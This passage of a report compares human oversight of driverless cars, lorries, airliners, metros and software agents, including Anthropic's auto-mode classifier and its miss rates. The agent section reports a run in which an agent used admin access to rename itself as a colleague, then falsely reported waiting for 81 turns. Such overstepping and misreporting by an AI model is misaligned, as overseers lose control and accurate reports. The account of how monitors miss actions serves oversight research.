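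Drivers can take much longer to resume control when there is no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over with no immediate danger, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed even longer, 35 to 40 seconds, to steer steadily again.

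UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. That is enough for the average driver but not for the slowest, so the car must be able to stop safely without help. Once it can do that reliably, the driver's main remaining job is to get it moving again, and a remote operator might be able to help with that.

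### An attendant in the car

A safety attendant is supposed to watch the road throughout the journey and brake when necessary, so she should be able to act sooner than a driver who has looked away. But she has to stay alert for hours when nothing happens. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The attendant had been looking at her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

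Uber had recently cut the attendants in each car from two to one. Prosecutors charged the attendant but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Unlike the operators in Elish's "moral crumple zone", she had a clear view and a working brake. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly and had removed the colleague who might have noticed she was distracted.

### Remote staff who advise the car

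Most driverless cars now rely on staff who may be hundreds of miles away. Several companies, including the driverless lorry operator Aurora (2026), described what these staff do in letters to US Senator Edward Markey.

| Company | What remote staff can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path | Steer, brake or accelerate in normal service |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the route, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Take direct control while the car is moving faster than 2 mph |
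| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Drive the car |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Drive the car |
| Aurora | Give the lorry information or advice | Drive the lorry |

Waymo makes one exception. If a car stops next to the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can prompt it to move a short distance out of the lane at 2 mph. Waymo said in a February 2026 letter that this tool had not been used outside training.

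According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet has since grown, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports a recall of about 4,500 cars in November. A comment republished in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* claims that China long required about one remote operator for every three cars but has since relaxed the rule. At the earlier ratio, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 people on duty in February.

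Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, so 70 people on duty around the clock works out to about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. Remote advice is therefore far cheaper than an attendant. But no supervisor watches each Waymo car continuously, as one would in the form of stop capacity called intervention. The software has to detect that it needs help, as the agents in the clinical audits had to detect when they were unsure, so a car may never send a request if its software makes a mistake with high confidence.

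The companies also told Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but this does not always work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' safety depends on people.

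### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, a car with no one on board, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, made an injury much worse by moving to the side of the road. Koopman reconstructed the sequence of events from investigations that the company commissioned.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in the next lane |
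| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, and braking at once would have avoided hitting her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stopped with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected while the car was still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detected a slipping wheel and began a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

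The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the intended response was to clear the lane. It had also got the car's position wrong. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, so moving it had little benefit. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

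Remote staff could see and hear what was happening, but the car had moved again without waiting for them. Koopman thinks it should have needed their approval first. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of criticism of earlier incidents in which stalled robotaxis blocked traffic.

Approval would have added little delay here because collisions are rare. If a fleet drives four million miles a week, has a collision every 50,000 miles and waits one minute for a person each time, the total delay is 80 minutes a week. On a freeway the wait could be dangerous, since another vehicle might hit the stopped car, but this collision happened on a city street with a 25 mph limit.

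Koopman also argues that an attendant in the car could have prevented the dragging. The takeover studies suggest that this is optimistic. An attendant who braked 2.72 seconds after the impact would have done so almost a second after the car started moving again. That would probably still have shortened the drag, and a more alert attendant might have braked before the car hit the pedestrian.

Cruise then made it harder for regulators to decide whether to withdraw its cars. In a report filed by Cruise (2024), the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise tried to show regulators a video of the whole accident, but poor internet connections interfered, and staff did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise also recalled the software in 950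 vehicles because it could make a car pull over when it should stay still, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms the move. The cars therefore also depend on software to recognise when someone is trapped underneath.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully but sometimes requested a "confirmation check". Hoodline (2025) describes this as a safeguard that lets a car contact remote staff when it is unsure how to proceed. Too many cars requested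 these checks at once that day.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives Waymo's figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. SFCTA, the county transport authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

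A simple calculation shows how such a backlog can arise. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds to answer. This keeps 25 of 70 workers busy. If 800 of the cars start sending a request every five minutes, the fleet makes about 197 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 140. After ten minutes, more than 500 requests are waiting, unless so many cars are stuck that few are left to send new ones.

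The delays also affected people who weren't using the service. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m. This was because suspending new rides did not clear the cars already in the road.

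SFMTA cautions that the power cut itself caused much of the disruption and that city records can't precisely separate its effects from those of the stopped cars. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the stoppages an "operational management failure". A company can prepare for such a surge by keeping extra remote staff and retrieval crews on call. But remote staff cannot help if the connection fails, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

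Waymo said it would change its software and train more people for the hotline. Fewer confirmation checks would shorten the queue but remove a safeguard, so Waymo must decide how doubtful a case should be before a person checks it, as a hospital does when it sends doubtful cases to a doctor. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises with city agencies to test them.

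### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so requiring driverless cars to be nearly perfect before their release could lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the research institute RAND. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

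RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* models 500 scenarios that differ in when automated vehicles are introduced, how fast people adopt them and how fast the vehicles improve. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports RAND's finding that early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the short-term scenarios and all the long-term ones, in some cases hundreds of thousands over 30 years.

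An important assumption is that driverless cars improve faster once they are on the road. If they drive a fraction m of all miles and are safer than human drivers by a fraction s, they prevent about 40,000 × m × s deaths a year. They would prevent 200 deaths a year if they drove 5% of miles and were 10% safer, and 18,000 if they drove half of all miles and were 90% safer. Ten years of early use at the lower level would save about 2,000 lives directly, but reaching the higher level three years sooner would save 54,000.

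By the same calculation, if a badly handled accident delayed the later stage by three years, the loss would be many times the benefit of an early start. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide after the collision, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Checks that prevent such accidents may therefore speed up deployment, even if they slow the individual car. A company also still gains road experience from cars that carry an attendant.

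### What the crash data show

Waymo's results are much better than the 10% in RAND's early-release policy. The company told Markey that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 85% fewer such crashes over the first 56.7 million miles. They all worked for Waymo, though a journal reviewed the study.

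The human crash benchmark is disputed because people often fail to report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report nearly every contact. Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing human crashes. This matters less for crashes with serious injuries, which are harder to leave unreported.

The data are too limited to show the effect on deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 127 million miles of average driving would be expected to result in about 1.5 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would still have roughly a one in five chance of no deaths over that distance. The results also cover only Waymo's cars, operating with remote help in places Waymo chose, so they are weak evidence about other companies or about how the cars would perform without remote staff.

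A low crash rate can also hide dangers that have not yet led to a crash. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the company's crash rate with California's decision to ban its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Three cars had driven into an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state called this an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway rides in every city but kept testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel.

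This withdrawal caused relatively little disruption. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets, where it has most of its experience, and it had staff who could drive the test cars. An order to stop the whole service would have been far more disruptive and would have removed cars from the roads where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

### Human operators in lorries

Drivers account for much of the cost of moving freight, so requiring a person on board removes much of the benefit of automation. The Teamsters union, which represents many American lorry drivers, has campaigned for such rules to protect jobs and safety. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained human operator in self-driving vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds, and it passed a similar one in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, saying existing law already gave the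 state enough power to regulate the technology.

California's motor vehicle department had meanwhile kept driverless lorries of that size off public roads. In April 2025 it proposed letting companies test them in stages, first with a safety driver and then without one, before they could apply to operate commercially. As with prescription renewals in Utah, the human check would be strictest when there is least evidence about the system.

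The American Transportation Research Institute, which is funded by the trucking industry but does not sell self-driving technology, puts driver wages at about $0.80 a mile and benefits at $0.20, out of a total cost of $2.26 (*An Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking*, 2025). An attendant on the same pay and benefits would account for about 44% of the present cost. If the usual limit of 11 hours' driving also applied to the attendant, the lorry would stand idle for more than half the day or need a second attendant.

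The cost of attendants is hard to justify by lives saved alone. At $1 a mile, they cost $100 million per 100 million miles. Crashes involving large lorries kill fewer than two people over that distance, so even if attendants prevented every death, each life saved would cost more than $50 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13 million to $14 million, so attendants would have to prevent at least seven deaths per 100 million miles to justify their cost on that basis.

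An untested lorry could be that dangerous, which is a good reason to keep an attendant on board during trials. A permanent requirement needs a different justification, such as the jobs it preserves or the injuries and blocked roads that the calculation leaves out. An attendant is also useful after a breakdown, because federal rules require drivers to set out warning devices within ten minutes of stopping on a highway, and remote staff cannot do that.

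Aurora says that if its remote staff do not respond, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A lorry needs more room than a car to do this, so its safety depends partly on the road having a wide enough shoulder.

### One pilot on duty in cruise

Airlines normally have two pilots at the controls throughout a flight. Long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which would save at least one salary on many long routes.

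The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it was as safe as having two pilots on duty. The pilot on duty might fall asleep or become ill, would have no colleague to catch mistakes, and would have to leave the controls unattended to use the toilet.

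A resting pilot is a poor emergency fallback because people think slowly just after waking. On Air France Flight 447, the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He returned about a minute and a half later, but the crew did not recover from the stall. The accident shows how little a resting pilot may be able to do in the time available. It doesn't show that a second pilot always helps, since two other pilots had been at the controls.

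The EASA study leaves open whether better cockpits could change its conclusion. An aircraft might monitor the pilot's alertness, or land itself if she became incapacitated. Some small planes already have an emergency button that makes the aircraft choose an airport and land. On an airliner, such a system would have to work in bad weather and with damaged equipment, when a crew most needs a second pilot. Removing that pilot could also reduce the practice that pilots need to maintain their manual flying skills.

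### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even two pilots can fail to override an automated system if the override is too hard to use. MCAS, which was conventional software and not AI, could automatically push the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX down. It contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing added MCAS to make the plane handle more like earlier models, and pilots' manuals did not describe it.

MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with switches on his control column, but each time he stopped, the software could start again five seconds later. The day before, a crew on the same aircraft had survived the same fault by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail,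 with help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit.

After the crash, Boeing told airlines to use those cut-off switches. In March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them. They then had to adjust the tail with a hand-turned wheel, but the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They had left the engines at high power, which added to the speed. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

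Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault within four seconds. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic. The pilots in both 737 MAX crashes faced several other alarms at the same time.

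Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States. Withdrawing the plane was effective, but it cost Boeing around $20 billion, and airlines cancelled flights and kept older aircraft in service. In the corrected design, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots, which does more for safety than faster pilot reactions could.

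### Why passengers accept driverless metros

Driverless trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s. By 2018, 64 fully automated metro lines ran in 42 cities, according to UITP, the association of public transport operators. Few passengers now object, even though there may be nobody on board who can drive the train.

A metro avoids most of the difficulties a car faces. It runs on a closed track, often with platform doors that keep people off the rails, and the signalling system monitors where the other trains are. If something goes wrong, the train can usually brake at once and wait for the control room. The main exception is a fire in a tunnel, when it is normally safer to continue to the next station.

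The savings are also substantial. Cohen, Barron and colleagues found in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (2015) that automation could reduce staff by 30% to 70%. Operators can add trains at short notice because they don't need to find drivers. When Paris automated Line 1, a project completed in 2012, the operator moved the drivers to other work, removing one of the main reasons for opposition. Many driverless lines still have staff on trains and platforms who can calm passengers or lead an evacuation.

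A railway loses manual driving as a fallback if it no longer has drivers. Washington's metro used to run its trains automatically with a driver in the cab. In June 2009, its signalling system failed to detect a stopped train, and another train ran into it, killing nine people. The second train's driver applied the emergency brake too late. The metro then switched to manual driving, which it could do because every train still had a driver, and did not begin to return to automatic operation until December 2024. A fully driverless line with the same fault would probably have had to close while it trained drivers.

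### Six features across four kinds of transport

| | Driverless cars | Lorries | Airliners | Metros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Under a second in a collision, longer once stopped | As for cars, but braking takes longer | Seconds in an emergency, longer in cruise | Seconds, but the train can brake first |
| Vehicles per person | About 43 at Waymo | One with an attendant, more with remote staff | One aircraft for two pilots | A whole line for a control room |
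| Safe state | Parked out of traffic | Parked on a wide shoulder with warnings out | On a runway | Stopped on the track or at a platform |
| Reversing an error | Easy for a wrong turn, impossible for a death | The same, with heavier collisions | Possible with enough height and time | Easy for a delay, impossible for a death |
| Many copies failing together | Stalled cars block a city | Lorries block a freight route | Regulators may ground every plane of one type | A whole line stops |
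| Working without the system | People can drive instead | Possible while enough drivers remain | Pilots can fly by hand if they practise | Difficult once the drivers have gone |

All four can kill people, yet metros lost their drivers decades before airlines seriously considered flying with one pilot. The difference in safe states explains this gap better than the severity of the worst error does. A metro can stop and wait for somebody to work out what happened, whereas a pilot has to solve the problem in flight.

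Cars fall between the two, and whether a car should stay put or move can change within seconds. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while the Waymo that blocked the ambulance should have moved. Remote staff can help with that choice only if the car waits for them when a person may be hurt, and if enough staff are free when a whole city's cars need help.

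## Approvals, interruptions and withdrawal of software agents

A software agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running code, changing files or sending messages. The model chooses an action, a program called a harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. Unlike a car on a freeway, an agent can usually pause between actions without harm, so people have many opportunities to step in.

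*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

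A permission prompt would have let a person refuse the renaming. Someone watching the agent could have interrupted the long wait, and a review of the finished work would have shown that there was no server. An administrator could have removed the agent's access to the chat, but the account might already have had the wrong name by then. Stepping in later takes less of a person's time but can leave more to repair.

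### Permission prompts and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone is not proof of this, because a careful user would also accept most prompts from an agent that is usually right.

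Approval prompts can delay an agent for much longer than the few seconds needed to read them. Suppose a task triggers 40 prompts, and a user who is busy with something else takes a minute to notice each one. If she reads each in five seconds, she spends about three minutes on them, but the agent is idle for more than 40 minutes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so these delays accumulate.

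Many users eventually turn approval prompts off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

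Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but these users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions therefore steered the work, and the study did not measure how much harm they prevented.

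The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops help only if they come at the right moments, and the READY study of clinical audits found that a more accurate agent isn't necessarily better at recognising when it needs help.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company sees this as a sign that agents could handle more freedom than people give them, which supports the critics of delay. But a task can succeed even if the agent took a needless risk.

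Anthropic also used Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, but the true share is probably lower because Claude misclassified some actions that involved no one. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step takes the most time. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8% of the sample, appeared irreversible, though some may have been tests rather than real work.

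### Step limits in deployed agents

Many companies control their agents much more closely. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, including 86 whose systems were in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about step limits, 68% said their agent took about ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene, and 47% said it took fewer than five.

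Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of respondents depend primarily on people to evaluate the agent's output. Only 31 respondents answered this question, and they could choose several methods, so the figure shows how common human checking is rather than how heavily teams rely on it. About half (52%) also used another AI model to judge the output.

Many of these companies lose little when an agent has to wait for a person. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, sometimes overnight. One team's agent proposes repairs to computer systems, and engineers carry them out. The teams accepted less capable agents in return for more reliable ones, so their main obstacle to automation was the agents' errors rather than the reviewers' speed.

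Checking an agent's work after five or ten steps could catch an early error before the agent builds on it. Fortune (2026) describes research at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which found that agents drift further from reality the longer they reason without checking their surroundings. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error occurred less than a fifth of the way through, long before the failure became visible.

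Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own networks and finished in November 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so companies may have loosened the limits they set on agents.

### Reviewing twice as much code

When an agent works alone for longer, more of the human checking happens at the end. In software, a developer normally submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The analysis covers 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

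After ten months, the company was close to its target and the AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the fixes they made after merging.

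Output doubled even though, according to the bottleneck argument, human review should have limited the gain. The company was able to relax that limit by letting software do more of the reviewing and letting people review less thoroughly.

It is less clear what the company lost by relaxing human review. The flat reversal rate could mean that human reviewers had caught few serious errors, that automated review now catches those errors instead, or that some errors had yet to surface, since the steepest rise in AI-written changes came after November 2025. A flat rate also allows more mistakes in total as the number of changes grows. If developers reverse 2% of changes, doubling the changes from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the reversals from 20 to 40. Code review also helps colleagues learn how the code works, which reversal rates do not measure.

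The company did not assign AI tools at random, and it paid for unlimited use of them. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

Human attention to code seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on changes with no detectable use of AI. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific developers account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that, in open-source projects, 79% of merged changes made by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

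### Approving by risk

If people accept nearly every approval prompt, a company can ask them less often and let software handle most approvals. Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The agent can read and search files without approval because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without approval because the user can review those edits and restore an earlier version. A separate AI model, the classifier, evaluates all other actions, including operating system commands and requests to websites.

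The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

| | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's wishes but got through, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
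| Artificial attempts to leak data that got through, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false stops but misses more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily approved overwriting the project's history.

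The classifier blocks 83% of the unwanted actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it is about 200 times as likely to block an unwanted action as a harmless one. By the accuracy rule from the earlier discussion of overrides, it improves the average decision unless the agent is already right more than roughly 99.5% of the time. The human reviewers in that discussion stopped helping once the system they reviewed was right about 94.3% of the time.

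With 52 cases, the classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, but even 30% would barely change this result. A bigger problem is that the rule counts all errors equally, though one deleted customer database could do more harm than thousands of needless retries. Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure, and that it may be a step backwards for users who actually check every action.

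Amazon makes a broader case against constant approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that people are inconsistent too and that companies accept human mistakes because they are used to them (The Register, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He predicts that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compares them to emergency-room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree.

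Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity and narrow permissions, and the logs record which person it was working for. If the agent writes a script that causes an outage, that person is responsible. This could encourage people to set up their agents carefully, but an employee who never saw the script and had no practical way to stop it would be in much the same position as the operators in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

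Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents and would gain if customers stopped requiring a person to approve each action. Anthropic has a similar interest when it advises governments not to mandate such approval. In *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to take a more gradual approach, starting with close human oversight and giving agents more autonomy as the systems mature.

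### Errors that never reach a person

The main objection to requiring approval only for risky actions is that people see only what the filter sends them. In auto mode, a blocked agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. The system prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If the agent is running unattended, the system shuts it down instead. But if the classifier wrongly lets an action through, the user gets no prompt. Something similar happened at Citigroup, where a monitoring system had filtered out most of the relevant alerts.

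A filter for dangerous actions will also miss errors that look harmless, such as an agent asking the wrong colleague a question. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response corrected it. They used an AI model to classify the runs, most of which came from research systems answering test questions, so the percentages may not hold for agents working in companies.

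A company can partly meet the objection by checking a random sample of what the filter lets through. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already do this. Their AI judge sends doubtful outputs to experts, who also review a random sample of the rest. This can reveal when the judge has started to miss errors, as random checks would in the benefits office.

Fewer prompts should also relieve the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. But they give people less practice in judging what an agent is doing, a skill they need when deciding whether to stop it.

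### Cutting off one agent and starting it again

A company can often withdraw an agent by cancelling its passwords and access keys. Everything else can keep running if the agent has its own, but if it shares an employee's login, cutting it off also locks out the employee. Separate identities therefore let a company stop one agent without disrupting other work, which is also why trading firms have to record which algorithm placed each order.

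An executive who argued against kill switches in TechRadar cites AI models that reached real computer systems during tests because of a configuration error. The executive says no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

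Restarting an agent can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays a £400 invoice and then crashes. If the company restores it to a point before the payment, the agent may pay again. Ordinary software often prevents this by recognising a repeated request, but an agent writes a new request and may word it differently. Before the agent resumes, somebody therefore has to check which payments and messages have already gone out.

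### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A company may also lose an agent because someone else withdraws the model it runs on. This happened to users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The US government applied export controls to the model three days after its release, and also to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order of 12 June barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the ban would also have covered the company's own foreign employees.

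The US government imposed the controls after researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted them after 18 days, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. InfoCom reports that Mythos 5 initially returned only for selected American organisations.

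Anthropic's account suggests that the suspension was close to a false stop. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same security flaws. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The company also added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

The new classifier continues to block some legitimate programming requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026), a Russian report based on Reddit posts, says subscribers were also angry that they got only about ten days of included access instead of the promised two weeks, with a lower usage limit after the model returned.

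This disruption was small partly because the model was only three days old when it was withdrawn. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so most users could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. Going back would be harder after a year. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their instructions and tests to a particular model's behaviour, and that some keep old models running because newer ones break their agents. A company that had built its work around Fable 5 might have needed weeks to adapt and test a replacement.

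Finding a replacement from another supplier might not have been easy either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the authorities had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by InfoCom, points out that using several cloud companies gives no protection when a regulator restricts the model's developer. Similarly, a European company that keeps its data in Frankfurt may still depend on a model hosted elsewhere.

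The US government achieved this worldwide stop with export controls, without a dedicated shutdown power of the kind debated in Britain. The order targeted foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, because Anthropic could not tell its users apart quickly enough.

### Software agents on the six features

An agent's actions vary more in how reversible they are than most decisions in medicine, finance or transport do. The same agent may edit a file, which the user can restore in seconds, and then send a payment that nobody can reverse.

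| Action | How to reverse it | A sensible human check |
|---|---|---|
| Editing project files | Restore the earlier version | Review of the finished work |
| Changing a live database | Restore a backup, losing later entries | Prior approval |
| Sending a message | Send a correction, though people may have acted on the first message | Prior approval for important or outside recipients |
| Making a payment | Ask the recipient to return the money | Prior approval above a set amount |
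| Deleting data without a backup | Usually impossible | Prior approval |

People usually have plenty of time to decide whether to approve or stop an agent's action, because most tasks can wait minutes or hours. The number of actions is a bigger problem, because one person can't read everything that several agents do. It makes sense to review payments and deletions as they come up and leave most file edits until the end.

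Stopping an agent between steps is usually safe, but not always. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave each database with only part of the records. A company can reduce this risk by having the agent work on a copy and having a person approve the final switch.

Many companies' agents run on the same few models, so a faulty update or a government order can affect all of them on the same day. Each company can set its own permissions and approval rules, but it can't keep an outside supplier's model available.

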